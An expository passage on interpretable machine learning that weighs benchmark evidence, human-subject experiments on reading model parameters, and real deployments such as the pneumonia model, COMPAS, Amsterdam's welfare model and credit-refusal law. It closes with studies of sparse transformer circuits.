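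The opaque models have since improved, and the top places on the leaderboard now belong to networks trained in advance on huge numbers of tables, many of them artificial. Given a new table in which some rows have known answers, these networks fill in the missing answers without further training. By the same rough calculation, the EBM's error is about 20% larger than that of the highest-rated network. The EBM is also further behind when predicting quantities than when predicting categories. On the 13 regression datasets, its rating is 1,104 and CatBoost's is 1,497, although the margin of error is wide with so few datasets.

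Two features of TabArena complicate the comparison with Rudin's claim. First, Erickson and colleagues did not engineer new columns for the datasets, and they acknowledge that doing so could change the ranking. Rudin's claim concerns carefully prepared data, and a good column, such as a patient's change in temperature since yesterday, may help a linear model more than a network that can derive it from the existing columns. Second, TabArena usually scores an average of eight copies of each model, trained on different parts of the data. This averaging helps the linear and additive models, but a hospital that wanted one simple model to read might have to give it up.

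*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* reports that additive models remain competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets, but lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on interactions among many inputs.

### Images, speech and language

Such interactions are normal in images, speech and language. A dark pixel is evidence of a tumour only in combination with thousands of others, and the same tumour can appear anywhere in the picture. Linear classifiers on raw pixels misclassify roughly 8 in 100 images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, while good neural networks misclassify fewer than 1 in 100. The difference is far greater for photographs, where linear classifiers are close to useless. No model with human-readable parameters is known to perform comparably to deep networks at recognising objects or speech, or at producing text. Räz places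 these networks at the unreadable end of all four of his scales because they have many inputs, many parameters, highly irregular effects and interactions among large numbers of inputs. Researchers have trained networks in which most weights are zero, but these are far less capable than the best opaque ones.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* appears to contradict this by claiming that interpretable models can solve even the most difficult computer vision benchmarks. The disagreement is largely about the word "interpretable". The image models that Rudin and her colleagues developed are deep networks with a final stage designed for people to follow. One classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head of a known species, and adding up the similarities. A doctor could use a similar model to see which earlier X-rays a diagnosis relied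 on. But these models compute the similarities using millions of weights in the layers below, and those weights are no easier to read than in any other network.

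## Experiments on people who are shown a model's parameters

If readable parameters are useful, a doctor who reads θ = 38.0 in a fever test should be able to work out the test's result, decide when to rely on it and notice when it is wrong. Researchers have tested these abilities by giving people small models, often with every parameter on the screen.

### Working out an answer and predicting a change

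In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked each of 1,000 online participants to run three models by hand: a decision tree, a small neural network and a logistic regression, which puts a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve. The data were artificial and the inputs had names like a and b, so nobody could answer from experience. The tree appeared as a diagram, and the other two models came with worksheets that split the calculation into single multiplications and additions.

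Participants first worked out the model's yes-or-no answer for one input. The researchers then changed one number in the input, and participants had to give the new answer without a fresh worksheet. Slack and colleagues analysed the 930 participants who passed an arithmetic check and said they had tried properly.

| Model | Correct for the first input | Correct after the change | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
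| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would get each question right about 50% of the time and both right about 25% of the time. With the network, participants beat chance on the first question, but Slack and colleagues could not distinguish their answers to the second from guesses. So people can sometimes do a network's arithmetic without learning what it would output for a slightly different input. Some participants took more than half an hour to do the arithmetic alone.

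Participants made more mistakes on longer paths through a tree, where following five questions took about 17 elementary operations and following ten took 32. Every network needed more operations than any of the regressions, so the study can't show whether networks were harder because of their size or because of the type of model. The tree's advantage can't have come from meaningful parameters, because no number in any of the three models stood for anything in the world.

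Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied the complexity of rule sets, a type of model consisting of a list of if-then rules. They wrote the rules by hand to recommend meals or medicines for aliens, so that outside knowledge would not help. They recruited 900 people and analysed the responses of the 367 who passed the practice questions.

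Each extra line in a rule set added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, and each extra concept, such as a combination of symptoms that several rules used, added about six seconds. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out such a combination each time instead of giving it a name. Concept bottleneck models rely on named intermediate concepts, which may slow readers down in the same way, at least when readers have only just learned the names.

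No type of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and had excluded most of those who found the task difficult. However, participants were 9 to 21 seconds slower, and less accurate, on questions about a change in the input than on questions that asked for a recommendation.

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, tried to turn such results into a measure of readability. Their online survey received 334 responses, each to eight multiple-choice questions about randomly generated formulas. Half of the questions tested simulatability, for example by asking for the value of (5x₁ + 1)/cos(x₂ − 3.14) when x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 6.28 (about −41). The other half asked how a formula behaves as one variable moves through a range, such as whether its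 value stays within bounds or is ever undefined.

Virgolin and colleagues grouped similar formulas, multiplied the share of correct answers by the respondents' confidence, and fitted a linear model to the result:

score = 79.1 − 0.2·size − 0.5·operations − 3.4·(non-arithmetic operations) − 4.5·(non-arithmetic operations nested directly in one another).

Size counts every variable, constant and operation. By this formula, sin x + cos x scores 69.8, while sin(cos x) scores 66.2 although it is shorter, because the formula penalises nesting. This fits the usual view that additive models, which add curves together, are easier to read than deep networks, which nest them. The formula is only a rough guide, since it explains about half of the variation among 73 groups of formulas.

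It also doesn't account for what the numbers mean. The two ways of writing the blurred fever test, 2x − 76 and (x − 38)/0.5, both score 77.1, although a doctor can read the cut-off directly only from the second. The survey and the other two studies all asked people about changes to a model's inputs, and none asked them to predict the effect of changing a parameter.

### Pricing apartments with a model

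Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, went further and tested whether readable parameters improve people's decisions. They ran four randomised experiments with 3,800 participants in total, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model. The simplest version was

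price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

Another version used the same three numbers and added weights for six more inputs, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. The two versions were about equally accurate, and their predictions, rounded to the nearest $100,000, matched for all but one of the test apartments. Participants saw the two-input or the eight-input version, with its weights either visible or hidden. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. Any difference between the groups therefore had to come from how the screen presented the model.

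The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. They practised on ten apartments and learned the real prices, then moved on to twelve new ones. For each new apartment, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The second experiment repeated this with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused the first participants.

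People who saw the two-input model with its weights guessed its predictions most accurately, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected. The table shows how much larger the other groups' average errors were, in standard deviations of participants' average errors. These differences were calculated from the published test statistics.

| Model on the screen | First experiment | Second experiment |
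|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, weights visible | 0 | 0 |
| Two inputs, weights hidden | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Eight inputs, weights hidden | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Eight inputs, weights visible | 1.10 | 1.25 |

Visible weights helped people simulate the small model but made them slightly worse at simulating the larger one. Each of the larger model's eight weights had a meaning, such as the value of an extra bathroom, but using them all required eight multiplications. One weight may also have looked like a mistake because it lowered the predicted price for each additional room, which compensated for the overlap between the number of rooms and the number of bedrooms.

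Being able to simulate the model didn't make people follow it more closely. On ordinary apartments, users would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's predictions. People who saw the two-input model with its weights strayed from the predictions about as far as people who saw the eight-input model without them. The difference in the first experiment was only about 0.06 standard deviations (p = 0.5). The people who saw the two-input model with its weights did report more confidence in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

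Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented the last apartment to test whether people would notice a serious mistake by the model. It had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-input model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are, so it predicted $1,516,000. The apartment had no real price to compare this with, but people who weren't shown a model gave much lower estimates.

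People who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who could not. Going by the published figures, the gap was about $37,000, or 0.19 standard deviations, in the first experiment (p = 0.003) and 0.34 standard deviations in the second (p < 0.001). These effects are small to moderate, but in the opposite direction to what advocates of transparency would expect.

The evidence from a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms is less clear. It sold for $649,000, but the two-input model predicted $1,190,000. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report that people who saw the weights made larger errors when estimating its price, but seeing the weights did not significantly affect how far people's estimates were from the model's prediction.

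### Information overload or a convincing reason

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload, since people who were busy with the weights might not have noticed the strange number of bathrooms. They also considered anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, because participants gave their own estimate just after guessing the model's prediction. Those who knew the weights guessed that the prediction would be high. The others guessed lower, and seem to have assumed the model would allow for the odd layout.

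In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants priced all twelve apartments before they heard about any model, and revised their estimates afterwards. This made it possible to measure the weight of advice:

weight = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

Someone who moves from $800,000 to $900,000 after a prediction of $1,000,000 gives the prediction a weight of 0.5. This weight did not differ significantly between the two-input model with visible parameters and the eight-input model with hidden ones (p = 0.2). An appendix analysis combining both model sizes does find an effect of visible parameters (p = 0.001), and people apparently followed the model more when they saw them. People who saw the parameters were no longer worse at correcting the price of the three-bathroom apartment, having already looked at it once without parameters to distract them.

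The fourth experiment had 800 participants and used only the two-input model. Participants no longer guessed the model's prediction, which removed that source of anchoring. Half of them saw a red message saying that two of the apartments had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated predictions than people who did not, as before, by a little over a third of a standard deviation for each apartment. With the message, the gap disappeared for one apartment and shrank to a statistically insignificant 0.16 standard deviations for the other.

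So people are better at correcting the model when something directs their attention to the problem. But "overload" is a strong word for a display with two weights and a constant. If the amount of information were the cause, people should also catch fewer mistakes with eight weights than with two, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw no strong effect of the number of inputs.

People might instead have accepted the price because the weights seemed to justify it. Someone who reads that each bathroom adds $350,000 can see exactly where the $1.5 million comes from, and may mistake knowing how the price was calculated for a reason to believe it. The red message would also help prevent this mistake, because it pointed to the fact that should have made people suspicious. The experiments don't distinguish between these two explanations.

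The same weights helped the researchers find the mistake. They could see that the model gave bathrooms too much weight, so they chose an apartment with too many bathrooms, and they note that this would have been harder with a black box. Participants also learned from the weights. In a pilot study, people who had seen the two-input model's weights made first estimates for new apartments that were closer to the model's predictions, which they had not yet seen. Readable parameters may therefore be more useful for checking a model in general than for pricing one apartment.

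A newer experiment also found little effect on people's accuracy. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), 280 participants predicted demand for bicycles using either a transparent model, shown with plots of each input's effect, or a black box. The average error was 108.75 with the transparent model and 115.90 with the black box. This 6% reduction was not statistically significant, but a study of this size could easily miss a small benefit. Letting participants adjust the model's predictions had a clearer effect on their errors.

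### People who build models

Most participants in these experiments were lay people who were paid a few dollars to spend an hour or less with small models. The experiments can't show what a model's parameters would teach someone like a doctor, who knows the subject, may use the same model for months, and is responsible for what happens to the patient. They also don't show how people would cope with thousands of parameters, though many participants found even the eight-weight model difficult.

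Technical training doesn't always prevent misreadings. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197 to find out how they used two tools for understanding models, and whether the tools helped them find common problems in their data and models. One tool plots the curves of an additive model. The other, SHAP, is a post-hoc method that divides a prediction among the inputs. The data scientists often trusted the tools too much and misused them.

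Suppose the hospital's records leave some patients' ages blank, and the software fills in the average age, 54. If most of these patients are emergency cases with long stays, the age curve will have a sharp peak at 54. The plot shows the model correctly, and a careful reader would use it to find the fault in the records, but a reader who trusts it too much might invent a medical reason why 54 is a dangerous age. Rudin argues that readable models help analysts clean up their data, but this depends on analysts reading the curves carefully.

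Simple models may even encourage this mistake. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants understood the information in explanations of two models equally well, but they were more likely to draw conclusions the explanations did not support when the model looked easy to understand.

People's own reports of understanding are therefore weak evidence that they have understood. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested explanations that language models wrote to accompany plots about other models. The explanations raised participants' ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and of their trust by 0.26. The feeling of understanding statistically accounted for nearly all of the increase in trust. Neither rating measures whether participants read the plots correctly, and in the first apartment experiment people became more confident but their decisions did not improve.

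### Language models in place of readers

Because experiments on people are slow and expensive, some researchers use language models instead. They give a language model an explanation of another model and have it predict that model's outputs. They count the explanation as useful if it improves the predictions.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that language models can do well on this test without using the explanation. The models had to predict the labels that a classifier gave to short texts, such as the profession of a biography's subject. The researchers chose the texts so that the classifier labelled half of them correctly, which meant that a reader who always gave the true label would score 50%.

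Without explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour, the language models still scored above 70% on several datasets. To reach 70%, they had to reproduce at least two fifths of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because the same texts misled both. Poché and colleagues then added three types of explanation: concepts, the influence of individual words, and written reasons. These produced only small gains with three of the four language models, and the fourth showed the opposite pattern. In one test with dentists, physicians and surgeons, a method that gave words such as "teeth" as evidence for the label "dentist" scored the same on average as one that gave words such as "professor" as evidence against it.

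The fever test would have the same problem. A language model can predict from general medical knowledge, without using θ, that the test will classify a patient with a temperature of 40 degrees as ill. To find out whether the model had used θ, a researcher would need patients with temperatures close to the cut-off, or a clinic with an unusual cut-off such as 39.5 degrees.

An earlier study had tried to prevent this shortcut by replacing the real labels with names such as "Class 1". Poché and colleagues showed that this creates another shortcut. They wrote explanations that only revealed which real label each name stood for. These explanations contained no information about how the classifier worked, but they scored higher than all the genuine concept explanations.

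Poché and colleagues therefore recommend using more of the classifier's mistakes, choosing tasks that language models can't already solve, and comparing every method with an explanation that only reveals the labels. They tested language models with up to 15 billion parameters and without step-by-step reasoning, so larger ones may make better use of explanations. They found clearer gains on a difficult task with similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance, and don't claim that the models completely ignored the explanations.

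This makes it hard to interpret other studies that use such substitutes. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) asked judges, apparently language models, whether forecasts of consumption were reliable. The judges correctly called forecasts made from corrupted data unreliable 30% of the time, but only 15% of the time when they also received a written explanation of the forecast. The explanations accurately described how the model had used the corrupted data, much as the visible weights accurately showed how the other model had overpriced the apartment. The two results may have a similar cause, but a language model might accept a bad forecast for different reasons from a person.

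The apartment experiments were less vulnerable to the shortcut because they included a control group who saw the same predictions with the weights hidden. Both groups could use what they already knew about housing to guess a prediction, so comparing them isolated the effect of showing the weights. Researchers who use language models as participants need a similar control. They also need to ask some people the same questions, because an explanation that helps a language model may not help a doctor.

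## Readable and unreadable models in use

Hospitals, courts, city governments and lenders use models to make decisions that matter far more than estimates of apartment prices, and the people who check these models often know the subject well. A few cases have become famous because something surprising happened. People rarely write about readable models whose curves all look normal, so the famous cases can show how reading the parameters helps or fails, but not how often.

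### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, an American research project compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, according to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). On one dataset the best network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, but on a second the networks led by only about 0.02. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5.

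Another method in the project produced if-then rules. One was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying, the opposite of what doctors believe. The rule described the records correctly, because hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But the records showed who died after receiving the usual care, and the project needed to know who would die if sent home.

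The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned that asthma lowers the risk. They could have fixed this, for example by removing the asthma input and retraining, but they worried about similar patterns that they didn't know about. If pregnant women had also received unusually intensive care, a network might have recommended sending them home. The project therefore chose logistic regression. It had learned the same thing about asthma, but the mistake was in a single negative weight that anyone could find and change.

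Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the second dataset, which had 14,199 patients and 46 inputs, and trained an additive model with ten interaction terms. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.849 for boosted trees, so on these data a readable model was at least as accurate as the opaque ones they tried.

The asthma term was negative again. The model's terms add up to the log odds of death, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of death. The following invented values show how editing the asthma term would change the predicted risk for an asthmatic patient whose other terms give the average risk of 10.9%.

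| Asthma term | Odds multiplied by | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 (as learned) | 0.74 | 8.3% |
| 0 (term removed) | 1 | 10.9% |
| +0.3 (redrawn by an expert) | 1.35 | 14.1% |

Either edit would barely affect patients without asthma. The records contain little evidence of how asthmatics fare without intensive care, so they can't be used to determine which value is right, and a doctor would have to supply the +0.3. The repaired model would probably score worse on the same hospitals' records, because asthmatics in those records did survive more often. Someone who judged models only by their accuracy might therefore undo the repair.

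Caruana and colleagues already knew about the asthma problem, so finding it again is weak evidence that readers notice such problems. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which is better evidence because the 1990s researchers had not recognised either pattern. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more intensive care, and wanted to investigate before editing the two terms. The curve for heart rate exposed a fault in the records. It was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The recorded rate was zero for 91% of patients, apparently because normal rates were entered that way.

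A neural network trained on the same records would have no single weight for the effect of asthma. But a doctor who suspected a problem could run every patient through the network twice, once with asthma and once without, and see that the predicted risk falls. The doctor could even repeat this test for all 46 inputs. The average effect could still mask a group of patients for whom the effect is reversed, and checking for interactions would mean testing 1,035 pairs of inputs. So people would mainly miss the pattern in the network if they didn't think to test for it, whereas in the additive model they could see it alongside the other terms.

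Caruana (2017) later told an audience that a human expert must be able to understand and edit a medical model before anyone uses it. The pneumonia study supports this as a precaution, but an expert can miss a bias that changes the size of an effect and not its direction. Having cancer raised the predicted risk, as doctors would expect. If hospitals had also treated cancer patients more intensively, that term might be too small without looking wrong.

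A model can also be too large for a person to read. Caruana and colleagues trained a similar model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 terms. They showed the six most important terms for each of three patients instead of examining the whole model. As with a very large decision tree, a doctor could check one prediction this way and still miss a dangerous term that affects another patient.

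### A secret score

The pneumonia researchers could correct a weight because they could see it. Judges in American courts have seen risk scores from COMPAS, a model that rates defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. Its owner, Equivant (formerly Northpointe), keeps the weights secret. The company's guide for practitioners describes the score for violent offences as a weighted sum of five quantities, including age, age at first arrest and history of violence, but gives each weight only as the letter w.

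The company's own staff can presumably read these weights as easily as a doctor reads a linear model. If a court ordered the company to publish them, everyone else could read them too, but publishing an unreadable model's weights would not make them readable.

Keeping a model's weights secret has practical consequences even when the model is simple. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler reported in 2017 on Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York who was refused parole and then found a wrong answer on his COMPAS questionnaire. Because he didn't know the weights, he couldn't recalculate his score with the correct answer to show how much the error had affected it.

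In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid asked whether COMPAS predicted better than a much simpler model. They used records that the news organisation ProPublica had published on 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida. About 45% of the defendants were arrested again within two years.

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Predict "no new arrest" for everyone | 55% |
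| COMPAS | 65.4% |
| Logistic regression with seven inputs | 66.6% |
| Logistic regression with age and number of previous convictions | 66.8% |

They also gave online participants short descriptions of 1,000 of these defendants. The majority verdict of twenty participants was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS on the same defendants.

The two-input model is about as readable as a model can be, since its predicted risk falls with age and rises with convictions, but its mistakes were as unequal as those of COMPAS. Among defendants who were not arrested again, both models wrongly labelled roughly 45% of black defendants and a quarter of white defendants as likely to reoffend. The two-input model gave the same prediction to any two people of the same age with the same number of convictions, whatever their race. Nobody could have found the gap from the two weights alone,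 because it came from differences between the groups in age and convictions, which may partly reflect how the police choose whom to arrest.

Equivant replied that Dressel and Farid had exaggerated the size of its model. They had described COMPAS as using up to 137 features, but the company said most of these belonged to a wider assessment of defendants' needs and that the risk score used only six inputs. This makes the two-input model's success less surprising and suggests that secrecy was the main obstacle to understanding COMPAS. Equivant added that the study confirmed COMPAS predicted about as well as the field expects.

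A second reply, *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) by Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues, reproduced the original result but found that statistical models did better than people when people didn't learn after each case whether they had been right, or when they received more information about each defendant. These findings concern the human participants and don't affect the comparison between COMPAS and the two-input model.

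That comparison is limited because equally accurate models can give different answers. Two models that are each right about two thirds of the time could in principle disagree about two thirds of the defendants. In 2020 Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker tried to reconstruct COMPAS from the Broward County data. They concluded that it probably depends on age non-linearly, and that ProPublica had misjudged the role of race by assuming that this relationship was linear. The company could have helped to settle the question, which researchers had argued over for four years, by publishing its formula.

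### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's city government tried to avoid both secrecy and unequal mistakes when it developed Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. MIT Technology Review, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw examined the project together, and the Pulitzer Center carries the magazine's account, *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find a higher proportion of faulty applications. Investigators can demand bank records and visit people's homes, and more than half of their investigations found no wrongdoing.

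The city chose an explainable boosting machine, the kind of additive model that did well in the benchmarks. It used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and flagged anyone with a risk score above 0.56. In the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, a public description of the project, the city claimed that the model showed which data had led to a flag and that it treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

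Before the pilot began, the city explained the model's variables to the Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, the council objected to using year of birth as a risk factor, and the developers removed variables that could discriminate. This benefit of transparency depended on a list of inputs, which a neural network can have too. The council still wanted the city to abandon the project, arguing that checking everybody with an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

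The remaining inputs did not include gender or nationality, but other inputs can be correlated with them. The city therefore compared error rates between groups, a check that Krishnan's argument against interpretability would support. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the following results for the original model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
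|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The city chose the second row as its measure of fairness to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. By the third row, Dutch applicants fared worse. These figures imply that staff had judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones to be worth investigating. When such rates differ between groups, making one measure more equal generally makes another less equal. The judgements themselves could also be biased, and the city admitted that they were partly subjective.

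To reduce the gap, the city reweighted the training records and retrained the model. Among applications that deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from applicants with Western nationalities and less to those from applicants with non-Western nationalities. Among the other applications, it did the reverse. In tests, the retrained model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants.

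In 2023 the city tried the retrained model on nearly 1,600 new applications, and the bias reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that it wrongly flagged parents more often than other applicants, a bias the city had not checked for. The number of investigations rose, while the proportion that found a problem barely changed. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. His staff could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate.

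The city's own account is more favourable. openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and describes the bias analysis as inconclusive. The city calculated the totals that Lighthouse Reports used, and could not reproduce all of its own earlier results. The pilot was also small. If the model wrongly flagged a tenth of 800 women and 800 men overall, a 22% gap would mean 11% of the women and 9% of the men, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. The reversal may therefore be partly noise, but even on the city's account the pilot did not show that the model was fair.

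The model's curves were the same before and during the pilot, so reading them could not have revealed the change. A curve shows how much an earlier benefit claim adds to the score, but not how many honest women in next summer's applications will have made such a claim. As the researcher Hilde Weerts explains in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, people can only really establish discrimination once it has occurred.

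Even the cut-off of 0.56 could mislead a reader who took it to mean "more likely than not". More than half of the training applications were labelled worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. If 7% is also the true rate and nothing else differs, a score of 0.56 learned from data split evenly between the two labels corresponds to a probability of only about 9% among ordinary applicants. The city could have raised the cut-off to flag fewer people, but this would not necessarily have removed the differences between groups.

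After the pilot, the city went back to relying on caseworkers. Its tests had found that caseworkers, too, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The register's first claim, that people could see which data led to a flag, was true, but it didn't guarantee the second claim.

### Reasons for refusing credit

People turned down because of an algorithm rarely get to inspect it, so what they learn about it depends on the law. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, a court in Vienna considered that she should receive, among other things, the data used and the mathematical formula behind her score. The court then asked the EU's highest court what the law required.

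The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, that the explanation must allow the person to understand and challenge the decision (summarised in the court's *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, according to the German privacy blog datenschutz notizen. Explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result may be enough, according to heise online's *ECJ*. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the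 interests on both sides.

So the court did not require readable parameters. A company with a neural network could change the woman's income or payment history, run the model again and tell her what the result would have been. But she couldn't check that answer without help, and there might be many such changes, so the company could choose to report the least embarrassing one. The formula alone would not have shown her whether the company's data about her were correct either.

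The ruling builds on a 2023 case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority announced a fine of nearly half a million euros against a financial company that had not adequately explained automated refusals of credit cards. SCHUFA announced a new score based on twelve criteria, whose points consumers can add up themselves.

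In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses an application to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. One method it describes for finding the reasons is to look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average applicant. The following invented scorecard, with a pass mark of 60, shows how this works.

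| Factor | Applicant's points | Average points | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 22 | 25 | 3 |
| Years at current address | 8 | 15 | 7 |
| Missed payments | 12 | 28 | 16 |
| Total | 42 | 68 | 26 |

The main reasons are missed payments and length of residence. The lender doesn't have to say how these factors counted against the applicant, so she may not learn how close she came to passing. The kind of explanation the EU court described could tell her more. If a clean payment record is worth 32 points, it would have raised her total to 62 and got her the loan. With a readable scorecard, a lender can work out both the main reasons and this fuller explanation by hand.

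A neural network has no points to compare, so lenders use post-hoc methods to estimate which inputs mattered. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau wrote in a 2022 circular that using a complex algorithm doesn't excuse a lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. It warned that a lender relying on post-hoc methods must be able to validate their accuracy. In 2023 it added that lenders can't tick the closest reason on a sample form if it doesn't reflect the real one.

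Methods that explain a network's decision by changing one input at a time can fail in simple cases. Suppose a network refuses anyone who has missed payments or moved house recently, and an applicant has done both. Changing either input alone doesn't alter the decision, so the method would find no reason for the refusal.

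## Experiments on single weights in neural networks

Researchers can study what a single weight in a neural network does by checking which units it connects, or by setting it to zero and seeing which outputs change. By contrast, lenders who explain a network's decision by changing an applicant's data don't look at the weights.

In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues published *Zoom In*, an article about a network that classifies photographs. They looked for circuits, small groups of connected units that together do something a person can describe. One unit responded to cars. Its weights from a window-detecting unit were positive in the upper part of its field of view and negative in the lower part, and its weights from a wheel-detecting unit were the reverse. A person could interpret these weights only after working out, from many example images, what the units at both ends responded to. In the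 next layer, the network spread its information about cars over several units that mainly responded to dogs, an example of superposition. A weight leading out of one of those units would therefore affect how the network handles both dogs and cars.

### Networks with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to discourage this sharing by giving each unit very few connections. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each table to zero. The share of weights they kept shrank as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

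Gao and colleagues then devised 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a piece of text. To find the circuit for a task, they removed as many nodes as they could while keeping the average loss at 0.15, equivalent to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. A node is a unit or one of the numbers that layers pass to each other, and removing it meant fixing it at its average value. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall performance. When they removed only the circuit and kept everything else, the model did badly on the task.

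The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first layer, one unit is positive for either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head (a part of a transformer that copies information from earlier in the text) uses the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to choose the matching closing mark. Knowing this, a person can explain what each of the nine weights contributes to the task. But the circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the explanation covers only the nine that matter for this task.

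Another circuit determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or, for a list inside another list, two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far (the words, pieces of words and symbols the model reads) and compares the average with a threshold. The following invented numbers illustrate this with a threshold of 0.15.

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Closing brackets predicted |
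|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One |
| List inside a list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two |
| Longer list inside a list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | One (wrong) |
| Simple list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | Two (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of mistake from the circuit, then confirmed them. Long lists caused mistakes in the extracted circuit, the whole network, and dense networks of similar ability. These confirmed predictions are better evidence for their explanation than the circuit's small size, because a wrong explanation would be unlikely to predict such specific failures.

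Reading circuits this way takes a lot of work. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple, and still spent about a day on each. The third, which tracks whether a variable holds text or a set, was only partly readable.

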